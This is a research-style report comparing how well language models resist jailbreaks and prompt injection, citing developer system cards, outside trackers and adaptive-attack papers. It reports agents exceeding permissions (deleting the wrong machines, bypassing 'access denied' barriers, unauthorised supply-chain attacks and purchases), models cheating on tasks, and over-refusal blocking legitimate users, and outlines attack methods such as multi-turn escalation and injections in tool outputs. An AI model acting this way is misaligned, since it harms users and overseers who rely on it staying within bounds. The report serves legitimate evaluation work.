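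Even a small rate of over-refusal can affect more people than the attacks do. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the others, it will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. Refusal rates on tests such as XSTest don't directly show how often a model wrongly refuses in ordinary use, because the tests' harmless questions are written to resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses half of those harmless questions may refuse very few everyday ones.

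Developers can make tests of both harmful and harmless requests harder as models improve. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic reports separate tests for requests that break its rules and for harmless ones, with a harder version of each. It also reports tests where the context is ambiguous.

Refusing can also be unsafe. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would never point anyone towards people who could help. In its November paper, Anthropic counts turning away a person in crisis as a failure. For such requests, a grader has to judge whether the answer made harm more or less likely, which is harder than recognising a refusal.

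### Single prompts and whole conversations

Anthropic's paper also criticises tests of one prompt and one answer. People often get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth. In an example from Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intention to exploit vulnerable people.

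Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

A study by the technology company Cisco supports the case for testing conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives results for 15 models, including these:

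| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Part of the increase is expected, because a conversation gives the attacker several chances. Cisco's conversations averaged about five messages. If each message to GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.7% chance of success, about 13% of conversations would succeed. The measured rate was nearly twice that, which suggests that gradual escalation also has an effect, unless the conversations also involved easier targets.

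Amazon's model moved in the opposite direction, so testers can't estimate one rate from the other. The ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also changed, but this may be due to chance. If Cisco divided its 1,456 conversations evenly among the models, each had fewer than 100, which would give each of these two rates a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points.

The model's settings also affect the results. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), none of the public benchmarks or model documents that Cisco reviewed showed this kind of difference. Someone who compares an old model without reasoning to a new one with it could therefore mistake the effect of the setting for the effect of training.

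### Two public trackers

Two new public trackers apply the same tests to models from many developers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines four public tests with one the company developed, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests despite common attack techniques. The score is an average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests about the same subjects that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

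Because the index combines the two rates, its score can stay the same while a model becomes both safer and less useful. The separate rates show the effect of training more clearly. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models itself, without safety classifiers. These setups reflect what a determined attacker could use. A closed model's better score may therefore come from a filter instead of training.

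Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes separate results for each kind of danger. By early December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so they don't end up in training data, and collects attacks through its public competitions. For chemical and biological weapons, it tests models with single prompts and longer conversations, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

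The success rate per attempt makes models easier to compare, but it understates what a persistent attacker can do. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. In practice, some attackers succeed far more often than others. In one set of Gray Swan competition results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. Only about a quarter of the people ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 successes each.

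## How large a change do developers and outside testers report?

Developers report their largest gains against prompt injection. Resistance to jailbreaks improved later and less steadily, and the rate of forbidden content in ordinary conversations has hardly changed. Outside testers usually agree that newer models are harder to attack, but often find a smaller improvement than the developer reported. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute found that one kind of misbehaviour had become much more common.

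### OpenAI's results on prompt injection

OpenAI ran two tests of prompt injection on several models in a row. Both plant an instruction in the output of a tool that the model is using. One covers connectors, which link a model to outside services. The other uses stronger attacks and covers web search and function calling, in which the model asks another program to do something. OpenAI reports these shares of attacks resisted:

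| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

On the harder test, failures fell from 57.7% to 9.0%. The connectors score rose most between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the score on the harder test rose by more than 14 points over the same step. Something other than GPT-Red or its precursors probably caused these early gains, because OpenAI has trained its models against those attackers only since GPT-5.3.

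The scores developers report for older models can change. VentureBeat reported that when GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI gave its connectors score as 0.963, below GPT-5.4's 0.998. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000. The company explains that it tests the latest version of each older model, so the result may differ from the one it published at launch.

The *GPT-Red* announcement reports larger changes. A fake-reasoning attack found by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success in environments it had held back from training, but Sol had already been trained on injections written by GPT-Red. The 0.05% figure is therefore good evidence that Sol learned to resist GPT-Red, but weaker evidence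 that it can resist other attackers.

Those direct injections come from the user. Indirect injections, which are hidden in material the model reads, are a greater concern for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results that OpenAI added to its system card on 3 August, nearly four weeks after launch. Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. The rates were slightly lower for the two cheaper models in the family, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

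OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, compared with 3.77% for Sol, and on 0.01% of direct attacks. OpenAI had continued to train against an automated attacker. It also retired the two older tests because recent models scored too well on them, so neither test covers the whole period from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra.

### The same models on Gray Swan's attacks

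Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on versions of it. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. They come from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported results for 1,810 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

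| Model | Anthropic's comparison, July | OpenAI's comparison, September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5 here, although OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's injections and called it the company's most robust model to date. The smaller models in Sol's family did worse than Sol on this benchmark but better on OpenAI's own indirect test. Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and its own models did well in it, but Gray Swan supplied the attacks.

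Astra also clearly improved on Sol against Gray Swan's attacks, though by less than in OpenAI's own test. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attack success rates within 15 attempts, 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. That is a reduction by a factor of 3.5, compared with 18 on GPT-Red's indirect attacks. The calculation is rough because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model itself may not account for the whole reduction.

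Sol's two scores differ by seven percentage points because the two sets of attacks differ. Astra, at 8.5%, is probably more vulnerable than Opus 5, at 2.0%, but because scores depend on the attacks used, it may not be four times as vulnerable.

An outside test of OpenAI's models with a different method found a similar pattern. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, describes how the security company Snyk runs models as agents against attackers that adapt, then gives each model a risk score from 0 to 1,000. In August 2026, the scores were 221 for GPT-5, 136 for GPT-5.2, 92 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The risk score fell by more than 60% over about a year of releases, but only by about a tenth between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

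Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) report much less encouraging results in *ENT-IPI Bench*, a test of models working as business agents. All eight leading models they tested failed in most of the 147 scenarios. Their employer, Alice, sells AI-safety services and so has some interest in showing that models need protection. But a developer can also choose tests on which its model does well. A failure rate of 2% on one set of attacks is not a reliable estimate of the rate to expect in an office.

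### Anthropic's results, with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes more detail on prompt injections than OpenAI or Google, including how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. However, its tests have changed too often for the results to form a single series.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that very strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. In the 2025 competition, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. The benchmark's selection of strong attacks probably explains much of this nearly tenfold difference, and is a good reason not to compare Opus 4.5's 4.7% directly with the 0.2% Anthropic reports for one attempt on Opus 5.

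Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that attack success rates ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where the model was working and how many attempts the attacker had. In the worst case, the rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

The clearest comparison between two Anthropic models comes from attacks on agents that use a web browser:

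| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 3.70% | 0% |

VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.8, and The Space Lab reports those for Opus 5. Anthropic used 129 browser environments both times, so the tests were probably similar, though it may have changed the attacks. If the attacks were the same, the model's own failure rate fell by almost 90% in about two months.

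The difference was much smaller for users of the finished product, where safeguards check what the model reads for signs of injection and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they take effect. These checks had already stopped all but 0.5% of the attacks on Opus 4.8, so the better model had little left to improve. The improvement in the model matters more to a company that builds its own agent without Anthropic's safeguards. The better model's 0% result is also uncertain, because a system that fails in 2% of such scenarios would have about a 7% chance of passing all 129.

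### Google's models on the public tracker

Google has published less about its models' resistance. VentureBeat's comparisons of developers' disclosures list only relative improvements for Gemini 3, with no injection benchmark. The evidence therefore comes mainly from outside testers, who report a large change in rank. In the 2025 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% per attempt.

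By December 2026, two Gemini models had the best scores for resisting prompt injection on Gray Swan's tracker. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open Nvidia model, scored far worse, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

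The attacks have changed since 2025, so these figures don't measure Google's improvement. They do help in interpreting OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra was its most robust model to date. OpenAI was comparing Astra with its earlier models, which had been well behind Anthropic's on this kind of attack.

### Jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 brought no clear improvement in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI tested the model, without its outer safeguards, against attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes these results as directional, partly because it was still changing the test. The measure is also very sensitive when the attacker has a large budget, since a single harmful answer or grading mistake makes the model fail.

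Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The choice of prompts probably makes this gain look larger than it is. The system card for Astra describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attackers such as GPT-Red wrote them to get past GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected the older models to do badly on them. If the 59% comes from this set, as seems likely, it is partly due to choosing prompts that Sol or its predecessors were bad at resisting.

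However, selection can't easily explain all of the improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against the adaptive attackers, the test on which Sol had made no progress.

Both GPT-6.2 models were then less resistant to jailbreaks, which reversed some of the gain. OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries, but thezvi thought this only partly fixed the problem. The adjustment may also have blocked some legitimate work, as more cautious boundaries can.

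By outside measures, GPT-6.2 is still fairly hard to jailbreak. Gray Swan gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are rates per attempt, whereas the tracker's injection scores cover 15 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% per attempt is therefore a worse result than Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% over 15 attempts, although the attacks are of different kinds. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. In a Gray Swan competition that ended on 27 November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

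FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared four leading models in July by searching for universal jailbreaks. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

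| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

This supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 launched with strong protection. But FAR.AI ranks models by how well their safeguards hold, so the result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the model by itself was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's test is also deliberately basic and uses known techniques. UK AISI, which had much better access, often developed jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours.

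### Forbidden content in ordinary conversations

OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that it would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. Only two changes seemed unlikely to be due to chance. Sexual content became more common, and disallowed replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. Even these could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a threshold at which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change, and it did not correct for testing several categories at once.

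The lack of change isn't surprising. These failures were already rare, and most users don't attack the model, so training against attacks can't remove many failures.

Scores on OpenAI's difficult test prompts rise and fall by larger amounts. OpenAI runs these prompts on the model without its outer safeguards. The table gives the share of answers that were not unsafe. For the last two rows, another model plays a user in a long conversation.

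| Kind of content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 80.8% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Help with violent crime | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Mental health, long conversation | 75.3% | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
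| Self-harm, long conversation | 90.4% | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

Scores for hate improved a lot between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, while scores for help with violent crime got slightly worse. Scores for conversations about self-harm improved up to GPT-5.4, then fell below their starting level. The mental-health score dropped by more than 16 points in GPT-5.5 and then recovered completely. Evidently, the developer's improvements to its attackers with every release didn't lead to steady improvement in every category.

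Some of these changes may be chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 performs similarly to earlier models except on gore. The published gore scores are all multiples of 1/65, so the test probably contains 65 prompts. Sol's fall from 80.0% to 70.8% would then be six more bad answers, which could easily happen without any real change in the model. Terra and Luna fell to 60.0% and 58.5%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

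OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as Sol or better on all its safety evaluations. Among other gains, Astra was better at handling conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intention.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, and on this OpenAI's results and an outside test point in opposite directions.

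OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work inside the company, though still rarely. In one case it could not find three virtual machines that the user had asked it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others instead. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence was partly responsible.

OpenAI then reported large improvements with Astra. In tests where the model hit a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

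In simulated office work, Sol caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Customers normally get the models with standing instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, and with these the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The instructions changed Astra's rate only slightly, so Astra seems to have learned much of this caution in training.

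UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found the opposite trend. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes continued after UK AISI explicitly told it that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permission and did it anyway.

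Both sets of results could be accurate. UK AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, even if it is no more inclined to start them. UK AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI warns that its test with the shortcut involved only two planted services and provides little evidence about other tasks. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would still get far too favourable a picture.

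Gray Swan's tracker offers some support for OpenAI on a milder form of misconduct, cheating on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. iAfrica reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's high cheating rate, despite its excellent injection scores, suggests that how well a model resists attackers is largely separate from how well it behaves without them, although the two results come from different Gemini models.

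### What the gains cost

In published experiments on small models, the most robust training methods roughly halved the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that Llama 3 8B answered. Companies report no comparable drop. According to the *GPT-Red* announcement, training against GPT-Red didn't affect normal capabilities, and OpenAI's tests for over-refusal showed that the model wasn't simply refusing legitimate requests.

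The claims are compatible, since production models are much larger and their training includes far more ordinary work. GPT-Red's defenders also had to finish the user's task to earn a reward. But most of the evidence for the claim about production models comes from the company that trained them.

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.6 show the opposite trade-off. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, unsafe answers to the most serious prompts rose by roughly a third, while wrongful refusals fell by nearly nine-tenths. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the extra unsafe answers were and how often people actually send such prompts.

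OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely, refuses fewer harmless ones, and adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. If this is right, the gain in jailbreak resistance didn't come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Tests of the model alone also miss that the product's classifiers can block harmless requests the model would have answered. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they get in the way of some legitimate users. It lets users in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first hinder users more than it ultimately wanted, including in work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A security engineer may therefore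 find the product more obstructive even though the model itself refuses less.

Artificial Analysis provides an outside check on over-refusal by including a version of OR-Bench, a public test, in its index. But a closed model's wrongful refusals on this test can come from either the model or a filter, so the index is more useful for choosing a product than for working out how much a round of adversarial training increased over-refusal.

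Evidence of lost ability is equally indirect. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra 64.7, after an adjustment for length. OpenAI also found that Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding damage to a user's files (83% compared with 88%), but that both models were equally likely to finish a difficult task without causing such damage (44%). These results show no sign of a large loss, but each new model also benefits from other improvements, which could hide a moderate one. For example, a model that gained nine points on a medical test might have gained eleven without the safety training, and a comparison with its predecessor would not show the difference.

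## Do the gains hold against attacks the training did not include?

The gains hold only partly against attacks the training did not include. A trained model usually resists new attacks that resemble the ones in its training data, and sometimes resists different ones too. But attackers who can study a defence and keep revising their attack have beaten most of the defences researchers have tested this way. Breaking some well-protected models now takes these attackers hours, up from minutes.

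### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set is a list of prompts that testers send to every model, regardless of how it responds. An adaptive attacker designs or revises the attack for the defence being tested. This attacker might be a program that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, a model trained by reinforcement learning against the defence, or a person who has read how the defence works.

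A model can do well on a fixed set of test attacks by relying on patterns that an adaptive attacker can avoid. Suppose a developer trains an office assistant on thousands of malicious emails, most of which tell it to ignore its previous instructions. The assistant may learn only to treat emails with that wording as malicious. It will then pass a test of similar emails, including ones it has never seen. An attacker who realises this can leave the wording out, and the training may then give little protection.

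The training objective shows the same problem. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the loss on the most damaging version of each request in the allowed set A(x). A fixed test checks only some of those versions. If S is the part it checks, then:

*max over x̃ in S of L(θ, x̃) ≤ max over x̃ in A(x) of L(θ, x̃)*

A fixed test therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage the best attacker could do, so a model that scores well may still be vulnerable. Even an adaptive test can't prove that a model is secure, because someone may later find a better attack.

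The allowed attacks also vary widely. Xu and colleagues sort published jailbreaks into seven types, ranging from small edits in a request's text to conversations that escalate over many turns. They found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one method that works.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argued that language model researchers had forgotten a lesson from image recognition, where simple variants of known attacks had repeatedly broken published defences. To show this, they attacked 12 defences, most of which attackers had almost never broken in the original evaluations.

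For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best. Most of their automated attacks proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. People also attacked many of the defences in a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
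|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Marking trusted text or repeating the user's request | Above 95% for each |
| RPO | An automatically optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test that an injection should disrupt | Bypassed in every case |
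| MELON | A second run that should reveal an injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The three trained defences did no better than the others. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents, succeeded 2% of the time. When Nasr's team used an adaptive search on the same tasks, attacks succeeded 96% of the time. MetaSecAlign and StruQ train a model on example injections so that it will ignore instructions in the data it reads. These examples evidently didn't prepare the models for attacks designed to get past the defence.

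*The Attacker Moves Second* groups circuit breakers with methods that train on existing attacks, but their training uses no attack prompts. Learning a narrow set of attacks too well is therefore a less convincing explanation for their failure than for the other two methods' failures.

The filters don't change the model's weights, so their results don't measure the effect of training the model. But they failed for a similar reason. Most are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and an attacker can search for text that they misclassify. Many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, though the researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

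These success rates show that the defences can be broken, but not how much harder the defences make an attack. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions for each test case, with five attempts per session, so repeated attempts alone may account for some of the increase over the original results. Attacks on the filters also used the filter's own confidence score, which a real attacker often wouldn't see. The benchmarks differed, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

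On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the competitors, since only one of them had to succeed in each case. Automated attackers have improved since then, and OpenAI's GPT-Red did much better than people in the company's own comparison.

The criticism applies mainly to training on a fixed collection of attacks. Image classifiers gained meaningful resistance when researchers searched for new attacks against the current model at every stage of training, but they resisted only the kinds of attack that the search covered. R2D2 and GPT-Red apply the same idea to language models.

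### A defence that held, and the same defence failing

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested a defence against adaptive attackers by training a new attacker from scratch against each defended model. The defence, which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to react to a disguised request as it would to the plain one.

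During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request, and the model in training reads the disguised version. Both inputs end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The loss compares the two models' activations at these tokens:

*loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖activation on disguised request − frozen activation on plain request‖²*

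A second term keeps the model's activations on harmless requests close to the original model's. Since the original model usually refuses the plain harmful request, the trained model should also refuse the disguised one. To defend against prompt injection, the researchers use the user's task without the injection as the plain version, so the model learns to ignore the injection.

They trained five open reasoning models, each on about 100 disguised harmful requests and 100 harmless ones for the jailbreak tests. They trained separate versions against prompt injection, with 500 injections and 500 harmless examples. The table gives attack success rates before and after training:

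| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | New jailbreak attacker | New injection attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 0% | 96.3% → 59.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% → 2.4% | 100% → 14% | 100% → 63.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% → 1% | 100% → 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 1.0% | 97% → 0% | 90.9% → 49.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% → 11.2% | 88% → 33% | 100% → 96.3% |

The jailbreak result for Qwen3 8B is impressive. The fixed test used about 100 harmful requests that the model hadn't trained on. The new attacker then faced 100 requests, 15 of which it had practised on. It had 40 attempts at each of the other 85. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded, but all 3,400 failed. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval still allows for a true break rate of up to about 4%.

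However, the new attacker was fairly similar to the attacks used in training. Those came from PAIR, the rewriting attack, which used Qwen2.5 7B to write some of them. The new attacker was also a version of Qwen2.5 7B, and it started from examples in the style of PAIR. It learned from only about 1,800 attempts. The result is good evidence that the model can resist new attacks of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can resist long conversations, ciphers or the inpainting attacks that defeated other methods.

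In one further test, Shah and colleagues did use an unfamiliar attack, replacing the model's private reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply. All five trained models still refused at least 98% of the time. Ordinary users of hosted models usually can't replace the reasoning like this, but the test shows that the trained models didn't need to reason their way to a refusal.

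The same method was much less effective against prompt injection. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, fixed injections succeeded against the trained Qwen3 8B only 0.7% of the time, while the new attacker succeeded on 59.3% of 108 test examples. The new attacker had eight attempts at each example, which explains some of the difference. If those attempts were independent, its success rate would be about 11% per attempt, still some 15 times the rate for the fixed injections. These attacks only tried to make the model start its reply with a particular word, so the result may not carry over to agents with access to email or files.

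For Gemma, training reduced the success rate of the AlpacaFarm fixed injections from 76.9% to 2.0%, but hardly affected the new attacker, which still succeeded on at least 96% of examples.

Fixed tests can also rank two methods in the wrong order. The researchers compared activation consistency training with a version that trains the model to reproduce the answer it gave to the plain request. On GPT-OSS 20B, this alternative did better against all three sets of fixed injections, but the new attacker succeeded on 57.4% of examples against it and 37.0% against activation consistency training. On Qwen3 8B, only 2.5% of the fixed AlpacaFarm attacks succeeded against the alternative, but the new attacker succeeded 94.4% of the time, almost as often as against the untrained model.

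Jailbreak training made the models more resistant but lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 80.3% to 75.0%, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 83.1% to 75.2%. MMLU doesn't measure whether the models had started refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, a problem that didn't show up on a similar knowledge test in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments.

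### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack that beats one model often works on others, so an attacker doesn't always need to adapt to a particular model. The best evidence comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every behaviour the competitors targeted.

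Competitors succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they planted instructions in outside material (indirect injections), compared with 5.7% when they typed attacks directly into the chat. They tried both on models from many developers, so the gap suggests a common weakness at the time.

The organisers then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models generally worked well on weaker ones, as they did in the later competition. Models from the same developer tended to fail on the same attacks, so a new model trained much like its predecessor may have some of the same weaknesses.

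Some attacks needed little adjustment for a new task. With one template, the attacker only had to replace the harmful request, and it succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested against Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% against Llama 3.3 70B.

Gray Swan made a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and tested 19 models on it. A single attempt succeeded on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had selected attacks that worked. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also vulnerable, even though they weren't in the competition and so none of the attacks had been selected for working on them.

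More capable models weren't reliably safer. The organisers found only a weak relationship between robustness and scores on a difficult science test, and attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar abilities. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help either. These models are now old, and later ones do much better on Gray Swan's injection attacks. The weak relationship suggests that this improvement came largely from work on security rather than from greater ability.

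### UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, even though commercial products combine a trained model with filters and monitoring and so should be harder to break than the research models.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. People outside OpenAI therefore couldn't tell from this test how much the update had helped.

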